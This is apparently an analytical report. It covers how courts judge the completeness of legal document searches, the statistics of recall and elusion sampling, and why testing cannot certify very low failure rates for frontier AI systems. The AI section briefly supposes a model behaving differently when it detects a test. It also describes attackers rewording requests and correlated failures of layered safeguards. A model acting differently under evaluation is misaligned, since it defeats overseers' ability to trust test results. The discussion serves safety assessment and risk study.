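Similar vagueness defeated a privilege claim in *Victor Stanley, Inc. v. Creative Pipe, Inc.* (2008). Creative Pipe had given Victor Stanley 165 documents that it said were privileged, including emails to its own lawyers. It had tried to screen them out with about 70 keywords chosen by one of the defendants and two lawyers. When the software could not read a file's text, reviewers looked only at the title page. Victor Stanley noticed the documents and reported them. It claimed that it had searched the readable files by keyword in only about an hour, using an ordinary desktop tool.

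Judge Paul Grimm ruled that Creative Pipe had lost any privilege in all 165 documents. The company had not told him what the keywords were, whether the people who chose them knew how to design a search, or whether anyone had tested the results. According to the ABA Journal's *E-Discovery Disclosure Goof Waived Attorney-Client Privilege, Judge Rules*, he wrote that sampling was the only prudent way to test a keyword search. Creative Pipe had also told the court it would check the documents individually, and then gave up an agreement that would have protected it against accidental disclosure.

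A party that claims privilege after disclosing a document has to prove that it took reasonable precautions, as the published report of the case notes. Creative Pipe offered almost no proof, so Grimm could rule against it without finding that the 70 keywords were bad. He suggested that Creative Pipe could well have avoided this result by following the Sedona Conference's guidance on search methods. A few months later, Congress enacted Rule 502(b), which has much the same focus on reasonable care.

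Much of the difference between the two outcomes comes from who had the burden of proof. The café managers had to show that Barnes & Noble had searched badly, while Creative Pipe had to show that it should keep a legal protection after its own mistake. In both cases, gaps in the record counted against the party with the burden.

Government agencies in freedom-of-information cases, like Creative Pipe, have to justify their searches. In *National Day Laborer Organizing Network v. ICE* (2012), campaigners had requested records about Secure Communities, a programme that checked arrested people's fingerprints against immigration databases. Judge Shira Scheindlin accepted some of the agencies' searches but found that the agencies had not shown that many others were adequate. Often they had not said which search terms their employees used or how they combined them. Scheindlin would not assume that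 employees with no training in electronic searching had chosen good terms. She told the two sides to work together on a limited set of new searches.

### When the gap itself looks suspicious

The worst failure in these cases arose in a patent suit that Qualcomm brought against its rival Broadcom in 2005. The suit concerned products that used H.264, a technical standard for digital video. Broadcom replied that Qualcomm had helped to write the standard in 2002 and early 2003 as a participant in the Joint Video Team. Participants had to disclose any patents essential to the standard and license them free or on reasonable terms, so this defence could defeat the whole case. Qualcomm insisted that it had not taken part until later.

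Broadcom's only evidence was a mailing list from December 2002 that included a Qualcomm employee's address. During the trial in January 2007, one of Qualcomm's lawyers searched that employee's laptop and found 21 emails sent to the list. The legal team decided that Broadcom had not asked for them and withheld them. Four days later, another of Qualcomm's lawyers told the judge there was no evidence of any email to the list. The employee did not admit receiving emails until Broadcom's lawyer asked her directly.

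The jury sided with Broadcom. After the trial, Qualcomm searched the archives of 21 employees and found more than 46,000 requested documents that it had never produced. The trial judge ruled that Qualcomm had given up its right to enforce the two patents. Qualcomm also had to pay about $8.5 million towards Broadcom's legal costs.

In *Qualcomm Incorporated v. Broadcom Corporation* (2008), Judge Barbara Major concluded that Qualcomm had hidden the documents on purpose. Much of her reasoning relied on what the search had missed. The missing documents were too numerous and too relevant to have been overlooked by accident, and many employees knew about the events they described. Qualcomm found them easily with basic search terms once Broadcom threatened to return to court. Major also adopted the trial judge's observation that the company had found later documents that did not hurt its case but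 missed the earlier, damaging ones.

The last point matters most, because a careless search should miss helpful and harmful documents alike. A search that misses only the harmful ones needs an explanation other than carelessness, and Qualcomm didn't offer one. Its staff kept detailed records of whose computers they had searched, but the company produced no evidence that anyone had searched its key witnesses' computers.

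Major also sanctioned six of Qualcomm's outside lawyers, reasoning that the company could not have done this without their help or deliberate ignorance. The trial judge cancelled those sanctions two months later because the lawyers had been unable to use confidential communications with Qualcomm to defend themselves. The six lawyers then spent about fifteen months gathering evidence, and Qualcomm's own lawyers reviewed more than 1.6 million documents in response.

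The new evidence changed Major's mind about the lawyers, but her second order in *Qualcomm Incorporated v. Broadcom Corporation* (2010) still listed many mistakes. She saw no evidence that any lawyer met the relevant engineers at the start of the case to explain what to look for. The outside lawyers did not understand how Qualcomm stored its email, and they accepted a paralegal's assurance that searching the witnesses' own computers would only produce duplicates. When the 21 emails appeared, nobody asked what else the search might have missed.

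But the lawyers had asked repeatedly whether Qualcomm had taken part in the group. By their count, fifteen employees had told them on thirty-one occasions that it had not, or probably had not. Even the group's chair believed this. Major found that the lawyer who signed the discovery responses had made a "reasonable, although flawed, inquiry" and that Qualcomm's employees had misled him. She could punish the other five lawyers only for acting in bad faith, and the evidence did not show that they had.

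The two orders help show how far one can infer a bad process from a bad result. The missing documents strongly suggested that something had gone wrong inside Qualcomm, but they were poor evidence of who was to blame. Major's inference about the lawyers failed once she could see what they had done.

Her 2010 ruling was also generous. Qualcomm's lawyers had let the client's staff decide where to search, as had the lawyers in *Venator*, who breached their duty. But Qualcomm's lawyers had kept asking questions, and that apparently made the difference.

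### More searching or punishment

Courts treated most of these failures as problems to fix. Parker gave the housing applicants samples to check, and Scheindlin ordered new searches. Even Miller allowed Biomet's plaintiffs to get the remaining documents if they paid the expense themselves. But the judges in *Qualcomm* imposed heavy penalties after finding that the company had concealed evidence until the trial was over.

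In *Victor Stanley*, Grimm did not accuse Creative Pipe of cheating, yet the company permanently lost privilege over the documents it had disclosed, partly because its mistake was hard to undo. A court can order a party to produce a document it missed, but it cannot make an opponent forget a letter it has read. Grimm compared an order protecting the documents at that stage to shutting a barn door after the animals had left. An AI developer whose model has already helped someone cause serious harm would be closer to Creative Pipe's position than to Biomet's.

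The tolerance in the other cases therefore depends partly on whether somebody finds the error and how easily a court can then correct it. Broadcom learned about the 21 emails because its lawyer asked a witness a question that the witness's own side had carefully avoided, and the housing applicants saw the five mislabelled documents because of a technical slip. The published rulings can show how courts respond to gaps that come to light, but not how many gaps there are.

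## Can the completeness of a search be measured and certified?

Randomly sampling the documents that a search excluded, as Biomet did, can reveal gaps that neither side in a lawsuit would otherwise notice. Whether the resulting estimate of what the search missed is good enough for certification depends mostly on how rare responsive documents are and how reliably people recognise them.

### From a sample to an estimate

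Lawyers mainly use two measures:

Recall = responsive documents found ÷ (responsive documents found + responsive documents missed)

Elusion = responsive documents missed ÷ all documents set aside

Suppose a search finds 40,000 responsive documents and leaves 900,000 unreviewed. The lawyer reads a random sample of 1,500 unreviewed documents and finds 15 responsive ones.

- Elusion is 15 ÷ 1,500, or 1 percent.
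- The search therefore missed about 1 percent of 900,000 documents, or 9,000.
- Recall is 40,000 ÷ 49,000, or about 82 percent.

A different random sample might have contained 11 responsive documents, or 20. The standard 95 percent confidence interval for elusion is about 0.56 to 1.64 percent. The search could have missed from 5,000 to 14,800 documents, and recall could be from 73 to 89 percent.

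This range matters if the two sides have agreed on a target of 75 percent. The best estimate is well above the target, but the lawyer can't certify with 95 percent confidence that the search met it. If she read 6,000 documents and found 60 responsive ones, elusion would still be 1 percent, but the range for recall would narrow to about 78 to 85 percent, and she could certify that the search met the target.

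### When responsive documents are rare

Elusion is the share of discarded documents that are responsive. Most discarded documents were never responsive, so an elusion rate of 1 percent does not mean that the search found 99 percent of the responsive documents. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* (Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, 2026) describes that inference as a common mistake.

In an archive where 1 percent of the documents are responsive, a search that found nothing would have an elusion rate of 1 percent and a recall of zero. In the worked example, if the search had found 3,000 responsive documents instead of 40,000, the same sample would still give an elusion rate of 1 percent, but recall would be only 25 percent. An elusion rate is therefore hard to interpret without the number of responsive documents found or an estimate of the collection's richness, the share of all its documents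 that are responsive.

In an example from Ahmadia and colleagues, an initial sample suggested that 2 percent of 500,000 documents, or 10,000, were responsive. After the review, lawyers sample 1,500 of the discarded documents and find ten responsive ones. Elusion, the share of discarded documents that are responsive, is therefore only about 0.67 percent. But estimated recall, the share of all responsive documents that the review found, is 67 percent, with a range of 41 to 83 percent. That range is too narrow because the calculation treats the sample-based estimate of 10,000 as exact.

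When responsive documents are rare, a precise estimate of recall also requires reading many more documents. Lawyers often quote a sample size of 385 documents for an estimate within five percentage points, but Ahmadia and colleagues point out that for recall, all 385 must be responsive. At 2 percent richness, a lawyer would have to read about 19,000 random documents to find that many.

A sample with no responsive documents doesn't prove that none remain. Under the statistical rule of three, if a random sample of n documents contains no responsive ones, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, at 95 percent confidence. A clean sample of 300 is therefore consistent with an elusion rate as high as about 1 percent, or about 9,000 missed documents in a pile of 900,000.

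### Mistakes by the people who check

These calculations assume that the reviewer labels the sample correctly. Landow Aviation, a defendant in a lawsuit over collapsed aircraft hangars, cited evidence against this assumption in its *Memorandum in Support of Motion for Protective Order* (2012). In one study, two teams of lawyers reviewed the same documents and agreed on only 28.1 percent of those that at least one team marked responsive. This is far below the 70 to 75 percent agreement that Judge Peck cited because it excludes the many documents that both teams rejected. The memorandum also cited a 2011 study by Maura Grossman, a lawyer, and Gordon Cormack, a computer scientist, in which human reviewers found an average of 59.3 percent of the relevant documents, with a range of 25 to 80 percent.

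Such errors can bias the estimate in either direction. If the checker in the worked example overlooks a third of the responsive documents in the sample, she reports 10 instead of 15, and recall appears to be 87 percent. If she instead wrongly marks just 1 percent of the sample's 1,485 irrelevant documents as responsive, she adds about 15 false alarms, which doubles the apparent elusion rate and lowers estimated recall to 69 percent. A bigger sample would not correct either error, because she would keep making mistakes at the same rate.

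Lawyers can reduce some of this bias by hiding the original decision from the checker, who might otherwise tend to agree with it. But hiding the decision does not help when the checker and the searchers share a blind spot, as they did with the engineers' nickname in the pump case.

### Deciding when to stop

In many reviews, lawyers read the documents that the software ranks highest, and the software keeps using their decisions to re-rank the rest until the review ends. Responsive documents become scarcer as the review goes on, so at some point the lawyers have to decide that they have found enough.

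A common approach is to draw and label a random sample of documents before the review starts. After each batch, the lawyers check what share of the sample's responsive documents the review has reached, and they stop the first time that share reaches the target, such as 80 percent.

*Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) shows that this test is biased. Each check is another chance to get a high estimate by luck, and the lawyers stop at the first estimate that looks good enough. That makes the estimate too optimistic, though it would be fair if they had fixed the stopping point in advance.

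They prove the point with a large collection in which every document is relevant. The recall target is 50 percent, so the review stops once it has reached half of the n documents in the sample. Average recall at that point is about ½ × n ÷ (n + 1), which is 45 percent for a sample of ten and 49.5 percent for a sample of 100. The average shortfall therefore soon becomes small as the sample grows. But a certificate concerns one review, and individual reviews can fall well short of the average. With a sample of ten, about 62 percent of reviews would stop before reaching the target.

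Lawyers can make the same mistake when they sample discarded documents. Some teams draw a sample when they think they have finished, stop if it contains nothing responsive, and otherwise review more documents and sample again. Suppose 1 percent of the discarded documents are responsive and each sample contains 100 documents. A single sample has a 37 percent chance of containing no responsive documents. If the extra review left the 1 percent rate unchanged, the chance of drawing at least one such sample in five attempts would be 90 percent.

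Lewis and colleagues solve the problem by fixing the stopping point before the review begins. They offer a simpler rule that gives only a best estimate of recall, and a stricter one, the Quantile Binomial Confidence Bound, that comes with a guarantee. The stricter rule works like this:

1. Choose a recall target t and a confidence level, such as 80 percent recall with 95 percent confidence.
2. Draw and label a random sample that contains r responsive documents.
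3. Find the smallest number j for which the chance of j or more successes in r independent trials, each with probability t, is no more than 5 percent.
4. Stop when the review reaches the jth responsive document in the sample.

For a sample with 50 responsive documents, j is 45. If the review had reached only 80 percent of all the responsive documents, the chance that it had already reached 45 of those 50 would be less than 5 percent. The lawyers can check the count as often as they like, because checking does not change the target.

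The guarantee is that at least 95 percent of the random samples the lawyers might draw will lead them to a stopping point with recall of 80 percent or more. It holds for any review software and any order of reading. But it assumes that the labels on the sample are correct and that the collection does not change. Lewis and colleagues leave to future work the cases where reviewers disagree or the collection grows during the review. The guarantee also counts every responsive document equally, as recall does.

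The rule can require a lot of reading. If 1 percent of the collection is responsive, the lawyers must read about 5,000 random documents to find 50 responsive ones for the sample. They could use a sample of only 14 responsive documents, the minimum for this target, but then the review must reach all 14 before it can stop, and one oddly worded document ranked near the bottom could force them to read almost everything.

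Lewis and colleagues simulated this work on about 161,000 news stories, using nine topics and 100 random samples of each size. For one difficult topic, the worst run with the smallest sample took as much work as reading 152,324 documents. The worst run for that topic took the least work when the sample contained 129 responsive documents. For another topic, the worst run took 14 times as much work with 14 responsive documents in the sample as with 30. For stories about Algeria, however, the smallest sample took the least work. These stories were rare, so a large sample required a lot of reading, and the software found them all within the first 6,400 documents.

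A review that exceeds its target also disadvantages the client. Lewis and colleagues observe that a company that would prefer to hand over nothing, but must hand over 80 percent, gains nothing when its lawyers deliver 90 percent.

### Measure the result or trust the method?

Bauer explains that courts used to assume manual review was accurate and deferred to the lawyer's judgment unless the other side could show a deficiency. Once TAR let lawyers estimate what they had missed, specialists disagreed about whether Rule 26(g) required them to do so.

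Schieneman and Gricks wanted lawyers to measure the results of software-assisted review. They divided the review into five stages, from collecting the documents to validation, in which the lawyer samples the results before signing. Judge Grimm wrote an approving foreword. He had ruled against Creative Pipe partly because it had not shown that it tested its keywords. Gricks was a partner at the law firm that represented Landow Aviation, whose plan for reviewing its own documents included a validation test.

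Grossman and Cormack (2014) replied in *Comments on “The Implications of Rule 26(g) on the Use of Technology-Assisted Review”*. The fullest account of the exchange used here is by an opponent, Roitblat, in *Daubert, Rule 26(g) and the eDiscovery Turkey*. By that account, Grossman and Cormack argued that measuring each search is burdensome, can mislead, and is unnecessary under certain conditions. They said lawyers could instead rely on scientific studies of the method. They drew an analogy with *Daubert*, the Supreme Court decision that has federal judges assess whether an expert's method is reliable before admitting the testimony. They also compared document review to roasting a turkey, where a cook who follows a well-tested method has good reason to expect a properly cooked bird.

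Roitblat, an information scientist, answered that a search method's success in the laboratory may not predict how well it will work in a particular search. He also thought Grossman and Cormack had overestimated the burden of measurement.

Schieneman and Gricks have the better argument about what a lawyer needs to know before certifying a level of recall. The certificate concerns a search of a particular archive, and only evidence from that archive can show how well the search performed. Their argument is weaker if it requires every lawyer to take a sample, because a small dispute may not justify one. There is also no good reason to demand more from lawyers who use TAR than from those who use keywords or read every document, since those methods miss documents too.

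Grossman and Cormack are right that one small sample can mislead. A good study can cover many searches and use more carefully checked labels than a single legal team could afford. In their 2011 study, software-assisted review found an average of 76.7 percent of the relevant documents, while human reviewers found 59.3 percent. That result is a good reason to choose the software, but it does not establish that a particular search found 76.7 percent. In *Dynamo*, the software performed badly at first even though both sides were helping to train it.

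A study also covers only the method it tested. When critics compared software working alone with software followed by human review, Grossman and Cormack (2021) objected that their original study had not evaluated software working alone. A lawyer who relies on that study therefore has to show that she used a similar process.

Roitblat's objection is sound, and Landow's own figures support him on the burden of sampling. Landow estimated that human reviewers would need 20,000 hours for two million documents, or one hour per hundred documents. At that rate, reviewing a sample of 1,500 takes 15 hours, which is trivial in a case with millions of documents. The burden becomes serious when responsive documents are so rare that a useful sample must contain tens of thousands of documents.

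The two kinds of evidence work best together. Studies can help a lawyer choose a method, and a sample can show whether something went wrong when she used it.

### What courts have ordered

*Global Aerospace v. Landow Aviation* (2012) was an early test of the idea in a Virginia state court. Three hangars had collapsed in a snowstorm, and Landow had perhaps two million documents to search. It proposed to use predictive coding, a form of TAR, until sampling showed recall of at least 75 percent, and offered to let its opponents inspect most of the sampled documents. According to White & Case's *Increasing Judicial Acceptance of Computer-Assisted Document Review*, the opponents replied that 75 percent was insufficient because Landow had to produce all the responsive documents that a reasonable inquiry would locate. They did not address the lower recall expected from keyword searches or manual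 review.

Judge James Chamblin allowed Landow's plan in a short order that gave no reasons. Above the Law's *Virginia Judge Orders Predictive Coding Despite Plaintiff Objections* (2012) notes that the other side could still question whether the documents it received were complete.

CloudNine's *Is 31,000 Missed Relevant Documents an Acceptable Outcome?* reports that the software marked about 173,000 of 1.3 million documents as relevant. A sample suggested that 80 percent of those were relevant, and another suggested that 2.9 percent of the rest, about 32,700 documents, were possibly relevant. Recall was therefore about 81 percent, above Landow's target. Human reviewers with the 60 percent recall Landow expected of them would have missed about 68,000.

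Courts later asked for more detailed tests. Gilbert (2018), in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation*, set out a full protocol for a price-fixing case against chicken producers. Grossman, who had argued four years earlier that measurement was sometimes unnecessary, also signed it as the special master, a specialist the court appoints to handle particular disputes. The protocol required measurement for human review as well as for software.

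Under this protocol, a party that has used TAR draws 500 documents from those it marked as responsive, 500 from those that human reviewers rejected, and 2,000 from those that the software excluded from human review. It mixes all 3,000 and gives them to a lawyer who knows the case but not which group each document came from. The party then multiplies the share of each sample that the lawyer finds responsive by the size of the group the sample came from.

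Suppose the three groups contain 50,000, 100,000 and 800,000 documents, and the lawyer finds 450, 10 and 20 responsive ones in their samples. The lawyer can then estimate that the party found about 45,000 responsive documents, its human reviewers wrongly rejected about 2,000, and the software excluded about 8,000. Recall is 45,000 ÷ 55,000, or 82 percent. This calculation includes the reviewers' mistakes, which a sample of only the software's discards would miss.

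The party must also give its opponents every responsive, non-privileged document in the sample that it had missed. The opponents can then judge whether the missing material is important or only repeats what they already have. Gilbert's order describes a recall estimate of 70 to 80 percent as "consistent with" an adequate review but does not treat it as decisive. Depending on how important the missing documents are, a lower figure may be acceptable or a higher one inadequate.

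A few months later, Judge Iain Johnston ordered a similar check on a plain keyword search in *City of Rockford v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc* (2018), a dispute over the price of a drug. The plaintiffs wanted the drug's maker to sample the documents that matched none of the keywords. The company proposed only to discuss further keywords if the plaintiffs had reason to believe that something was missing. Johnston saw no reason why lawyers should sample after TAR but not after a keyword search, and the company had offered no evidence that the sample would be expensive. If the sample revealed a problem, he would reconsider proportionality before ordering more searching, and might make the plaintiffs pay part of the cost.

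Johnston accepted a 95 percent confidence level with a margin of two percentage points, which requires a sample of about 2,400 documents. The two-point margin is the worst case, for a rate near 50 percent. For an elusion rate of 1 percent, the same sample has a margin of roughly 0.4 points, which is still 4,000 documents in a discarded pile of a million.

The *Broiler Chicken* protocol also has a gap, because it applies to the documents left after any keyword filtering and assumes that the filter did not remove too much. In *In re Diisocyanates* (2021), an antitrust case about chemicals used in polyurethane foam, the defendants planned to filter with keywords, use TAR on the remainder, and measure recall only for the TAR stage. Sidley's *In re Diisocyanates Antitrust Litigation* reports that the special master, James Francis, found this unreasonable because the test ignored whatever the keywords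 had eliminated. If the keywords keep 60 percent of the responsive documents and TAR finds 90 percent of those, measured recall is 90 percent but overall recall is 54 percent. The plaintiffs in *Biomet* had objected unsuccessfully to the same arrangement eight years earlier.

Francis also declined to adopt the plaintiffs' plan. He recommended that the court deny both sides' motions (eDiscovery Today, *Special Master Recommends That Defendants Ordered to Resume TAR Process*, 2022), and the defendants then agreed to test the keyword and TAR stages together. The New York Law Journal (2022) concluded that a flaw in one side's method does not require a court to impose the other side's.

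In the patent case *Deal Genius v. O2Cool* (2023), a low elusion rate left the number of missed documents uncertain. eDiscovery Today's *Elusion Testing* (2023) reports that Deal Genius sampled 2,397 of 590,706 discarded documents and found two responsive ones. That is an elusion rate of 0.08 percent, which implies about 490 missed documents. But with only two responsive documents in the sample, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 60 to 1,800. Sidley gives a figure of about 530, based on a larger set of 660,000 discarded documents.

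The special master, Philip Favro, still concluded that the parties should consider more search terms, because Deal Genius had a history of trouble with its searches and an additional search of the discarded documents had turned up enough to justify it. His conclusion was sensible. Random sampling gives a good estimate of how many documents are missing, but it is a poor way to find a particular one, and someone who knows what to look for can do better with a well-chosen search.

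More recent disputes have been about what to disclose and which documents to test. Ahmadia and colleagues report that in *In re Uber* (2024), a case about sexual assaults on passengers, the company agreed to disclose its recall and the richness of its collection. The plaintiffs also wanted the numbers behind the calculation. Those numbers matter because a recall of 80 percent could mean 8 documents out of 10 or 800 out of 1,000. In *In re Insulin Pricing* (2025), both sides accepted that the TAR model needed validation but disagreed about which documents the validation should cover.

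| Case | Test or disclosure | Required recall |
|---|---|---|
| *Global Aerospace* (2012) | Landow's own sampling plan | None; Landow proposed 75% |
| *Broiler Chicken* (2018) | Blind sample of 3,000 documents | None; 70–80% as a guide |
| *City of Rockford* (2018) | Sample of documents without keyword hits | None |
| *Diisocyanates* (2021) | Defendants agreed to test keywords and TAR together | None; Francis rejected both sides' plans |
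| *Deal Genius* (2023) | Elusion test, then further searching | None reported |
| *Uber* (2024) | Disclosure of recall and richness | Court declined to set one |
| *Insulin Pricing* (2025) | Validation of the TAR model | None reported |

These courts increasingly treated measurement as part of a reasonable process, but none is reported to have required a fixed level of recall for compliance. A party can therefore run the required test, get a poor result, and still argue that it has done enough.

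### Generative AI as the reviewer

Law firms have begun to use large language models for document review. A lawyer writes instructions describing what counts as responsive, instead of labelling thousands of examples. The model then classifies each document and can produce an explanation. Ahmadia and colleagues, three of whom work for the review-software company Relativity, argue that to make such a review defensible, lawyers should measure its performance and be open about how they used the tool, whichever tool they choose.

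Ahmadia and colleagues recommend testing the instructions on a random sample before running the model on the whole collection. If the results are poor, the lawyers revise the instructions and test again. In most cases, they should also take a final sample at the end, because the collection may have changed and people may have overruled some of the model's decisions. The person who writes the instructions should not label the test documents. The model's explanations can help lawyers spot errors, but Ahmadia and colleagues warn that these may not reflect how it reached its answer, so they are no substitute for sampling.

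Grossman and Cormack have been more sceptical of validation by vendors. In another 2021 paper, they accused parts of the industry of using "pseudo-science" to promote products sold as AI. Grossman's *Selected publications* summarises their view that lawyers should demand evidence for validation protocols as well as for search tools. A "statistically significant" sample is not enough on its own.

Some of the 2026 advice supports this concern. Ahmadia and colleagues say a sample of about 1,000 documents is typically enough for a first test, provided a large enough share of the collection is responsive. If that share is 2 percent, the sample contains about 20 responsive documents. If the model finds 16 of them, estimated recall is 80 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval is 56 to 94 percent.

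Revising the instructions until the model passes also creates the bias that Lewis and colleagues identified, since each attempt is another chance to pass by luck. Drawing a fresh sample for every attempt does not remove the bias if the lawyers stop at the first good result. They need to draw a final sample, only once, and report the result whatever it is.

The model may also be better than the people who grade it. Ahmadia and colleagues cite a Relativity paper in which a generative AI system found 96 percent of the responsive documents and human reviewers found about 55 percent. If ordinary reviewers miss that much, grading the model against their labels will count some of its correct answers as mistakes. Ahmadia and colleagues therefore suggest that checkers label the sample blind, then look again at every disagreement with the model and log any decision they change. This should correct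 some of these grading errors. But the checkers never revisit documents on which they and the model made the same mistake, so the second look can only raise the model's score.

Any result applies only to one set of instructions, one version of the model and one collection. Ahmadia and colleagues advise that lawyers may need to repeat the validation if any of these changes. If a vendor updates its model in the middle of a lawsuit, for example, the recall figure from the old version describes a system that the lawyers no longer use.

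## Can a frontier AI system be shown to meet a safety target?

With enough realistic tests, a developer can show that an AI system fails less often than about once in 10,000 uses. Targets for catastrophes are far stricter, and testing alone cannot confirm them. Engineers ran into this limit with aircraft and nuclear software decades ago. Several methods that AI developers now use to get past it are variations on older ones and share some of their weaknesses.

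### How to write a target

An outcome target must specify a harm, a severity, a probability and a period. Buhl and colleagues' illustrative target, for example, is a yearly probability below one in ten million of an event that kills 1,000 or more people. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) call such a limit a risk threshold in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*.

A threshold can also apply to an event that comes before the harm, such as a terrorist group acquiring a biological weapon. Koessler and colleagues think the probability of such an event is usually easier to estimate, but that deciding how high a probability to tolerate is harder.

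British nuclear regulation treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per year of a plant's operation, and as broadly acceptable below one in a million. Between the two, many industries require a company to make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which typically means reducing it until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This requirement works much like proportionality in document search, so even a numerical standard can contain a judgement about reasonable effort.

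Aviation's limit of one in a billion per flight hour covers only catastrophic failures, which would kill several people and usually destroy the aircraft. *AC 25.1309-1B*, current guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, permits higher probabilities for less severe failures. The limit is about one in ten million for a "hazardous" failure, which might seriously injure or kill a few people.

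The one-in-a-billion figure comes from rough estimates. In the 1960s, British regulators certifying Concorde put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours. They estimated that the aircraft's systems caused a tenth of those accidents, so they set a limit of one per ten million hours for all system failures together. They later assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 possible catastrophic system failures and divided the limit equally among them, which gave one in a billion for each type of failure. The FAA does not treat this figure as a goal for the overall accident rate.

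For AI, Koessler and colleagues suggest a threshold under which the likelihood of cybercriminals using an AI system to cause a certain amount of economic damage must not increase by more than a certain number of percentage points. Regulators or companies would set both values. The threshold limits marginal risk, which is the risk a system adds to what would exist without it.

Marginal risk depends heavily on the baseline. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that developers variously compare a model with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or a competitor's model. They warn that total risk could then climb unnoticed. If each new model is allowed to be 10 percent riskier than the last, ten releases could all pass and leave the risk 2.6 times as high.

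### How many tests it takes

Suppose a system fails with probability p each time someone uses it. The chance that it gets through n independent trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below p, a tester needs enough failure-free trials that a system failing at rate p would have had no more than a 5 percent chance of passing them all:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

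n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 ÷ p

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is very close to −3 and, when p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. It is the rule of three that lawyers use for clean samples of documents, rearranged to give the sample size.

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free trials needed | Time if each trial takes an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 12 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 3.4 years |
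| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 342 years |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 342,000 years |

These numbers are minimums. If the system fails once during the test, the tester needs about 47,000 trials in total, instead of 30,000, to rule out a failure rate of one in 10,000. A system that meets the target can also easily fail the test. One that fails once in 20,000 uses, half the permitted rate, has only a 22 percent chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure. To have a 95 percent chance of passing, a system would need a failure rate about 58 times lower than the target.

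Buhl and colleagues' target is a yearly probability, so each trial lasts a year. A developer would need to observe 30 million years of use without a catastrophe.

### What the tests have to resemble

The calculation assumes that the trials are a random sample of real use. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that the same program can be much more reliable for one customer than for another, because the two customers use it differently. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to test a program in one setting and predict its failure rate in another.

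This is a bigger problem for frontier AI because some users try to make it fail. Someone seeking instructions for a weapon will keep rewording the request until something works. A determined attacker might find in an afternoon a failure that ordinary users would trigger once in a billion prompts. Test results would also be misleading if the model behaved differently when it detected a test.

The trials must be independent too. If a tester writes 300 dangerous requests and rewords each one 100 times, she has 30,000 prompts. But if the model treats all versions of a request alike, she has only 300 independent trials and can rule out a failure rate of one in 100, not one in 10,000. The research that Levy and Perl cite shows that rewording does change some answers, so the true figure lies in between.

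Finally, the system must stay the same. If a test reveals a failure and the developer fixes it, the earlier trials were of a different system. Littlewood and Strigini warn that the fix could introduce a worse fault, and that testing can give confidence in the new version only if it runs for a long time without trouble. AI developers frequently change their models, instructions and safety filters, and each change raises the question of whether earlier test results still apply.

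### Why more testing does not solve it

Two papers from 1993 argued that testing cannot establish very low failure rates for software. One of them, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system that must have at most a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A tester running one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, to see a failure, and a tester running 10,000 copies at once would still wait 114 years.

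Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion by asking what an observer should believe after a test without failures. If a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing, and the observer knows nothing else about it, there is an even chance that it will fail within the next 1,000 hours. With no other evidence, the observer would need to see a billion hours without failure to give the program an even chance of running safely for another billion.

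Finding and fixing faults does not solve this problem, because the common faults appear first and the rare ones remain. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command and control system that testers kept repairing. Between the 40th and 130th failures, total testing time rose almost twelvefold, but the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the trends from six experimental programs to the failure rate that aviation requires. On those trends, finding the last fault that had to be removed to reach that rate would alone take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

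An AI developer has an advantage over an aircraft engineer because it can run many tests quickly and in parallel. Butler and Finelli accept that a tester could confirm a very low failure rate for a system that runs quickly but is rarely used. A large developer may therefore be able to run three billion prompts, but somebody also has to judge the answers. At a minute each, that would take 25,000 people a year of full-time work. An automatic grader would be cheaper, but if it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, people would still have 300,000 alarms to check.

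A failure rate of one in a billion prompts may also be too high for a popular model. If people send it a billion prompts a day, it will fail about once a day. Most of those failures may be harmless, but testing the model on prompts cannot show how many will lead to a disaster.

Adding safeguards seems like an easier way to reach a low failure rate. In the 1980s, engineers hoped to make software safer by having separate teams write versions of the same program and using the output most versions agreed on. If three versions each fail independently once in a million runs, two or more will fail on the same run only about three times in a trillion.

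Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson tested this assumption by running 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are hard, so when one version gets an input wrong, the others are more likely to get it wrong too.

AI developers who combine several safeguards face the same difficulty. Suppose a company trains its model to refuse dangerous requests, filters the model's answers and monitors accounts for misuse. If each safeguard misses one attack in 100 and they fail independently, one attack in a million succeeds. But a request whose disguise fools the model may well fool the filter too. If the model still misses one attack in 100, but the filter and the monitoring each miss half of the attacks that reach them, one attack in 400 succeeds.

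A development method's good record on past projects gives only limited assurance about the next one. Littlewood and Strigini consider a method that has met its reliability target every time a company has used it. If nothing else is known, the probability that it will succeed again after n successes is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). After ten successes, that is 92 percent, which leaves an 8 percent chance that the next product misses its target. A careful process is therefore not enough by itself to certify a very low failure rate either.

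### How aviation and nuclear power responded

Aviation regulators kept the numerical target for the aircraft's systems but chose not to require a measured failure rate for software. Littlewood and Strigini quote DO-178's explanation that the available methods for estimating software errors did not produce results trustworthy enough. The standard therefore regulates the development process instead.

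The current American guidance follows the same approach. A manufacturer may be able to test a simple system exhaustively. For a system too complex for that, the FAA accepts "development assurance", which is planned and systematic work to find and correct errors in the requirements, design and finished product. The worse the consequences of a failure, the more rigorous this work must be.

Littlewood and Strigini criticized this arrangement because, in their view, regulators required a very low probability of failure, found that nobody could prove it, and accepted a different kind of evidence that fell far short of proof. The FAA argues that the arrangement is justified because aircraft certified this way have been acceptably safe in service.

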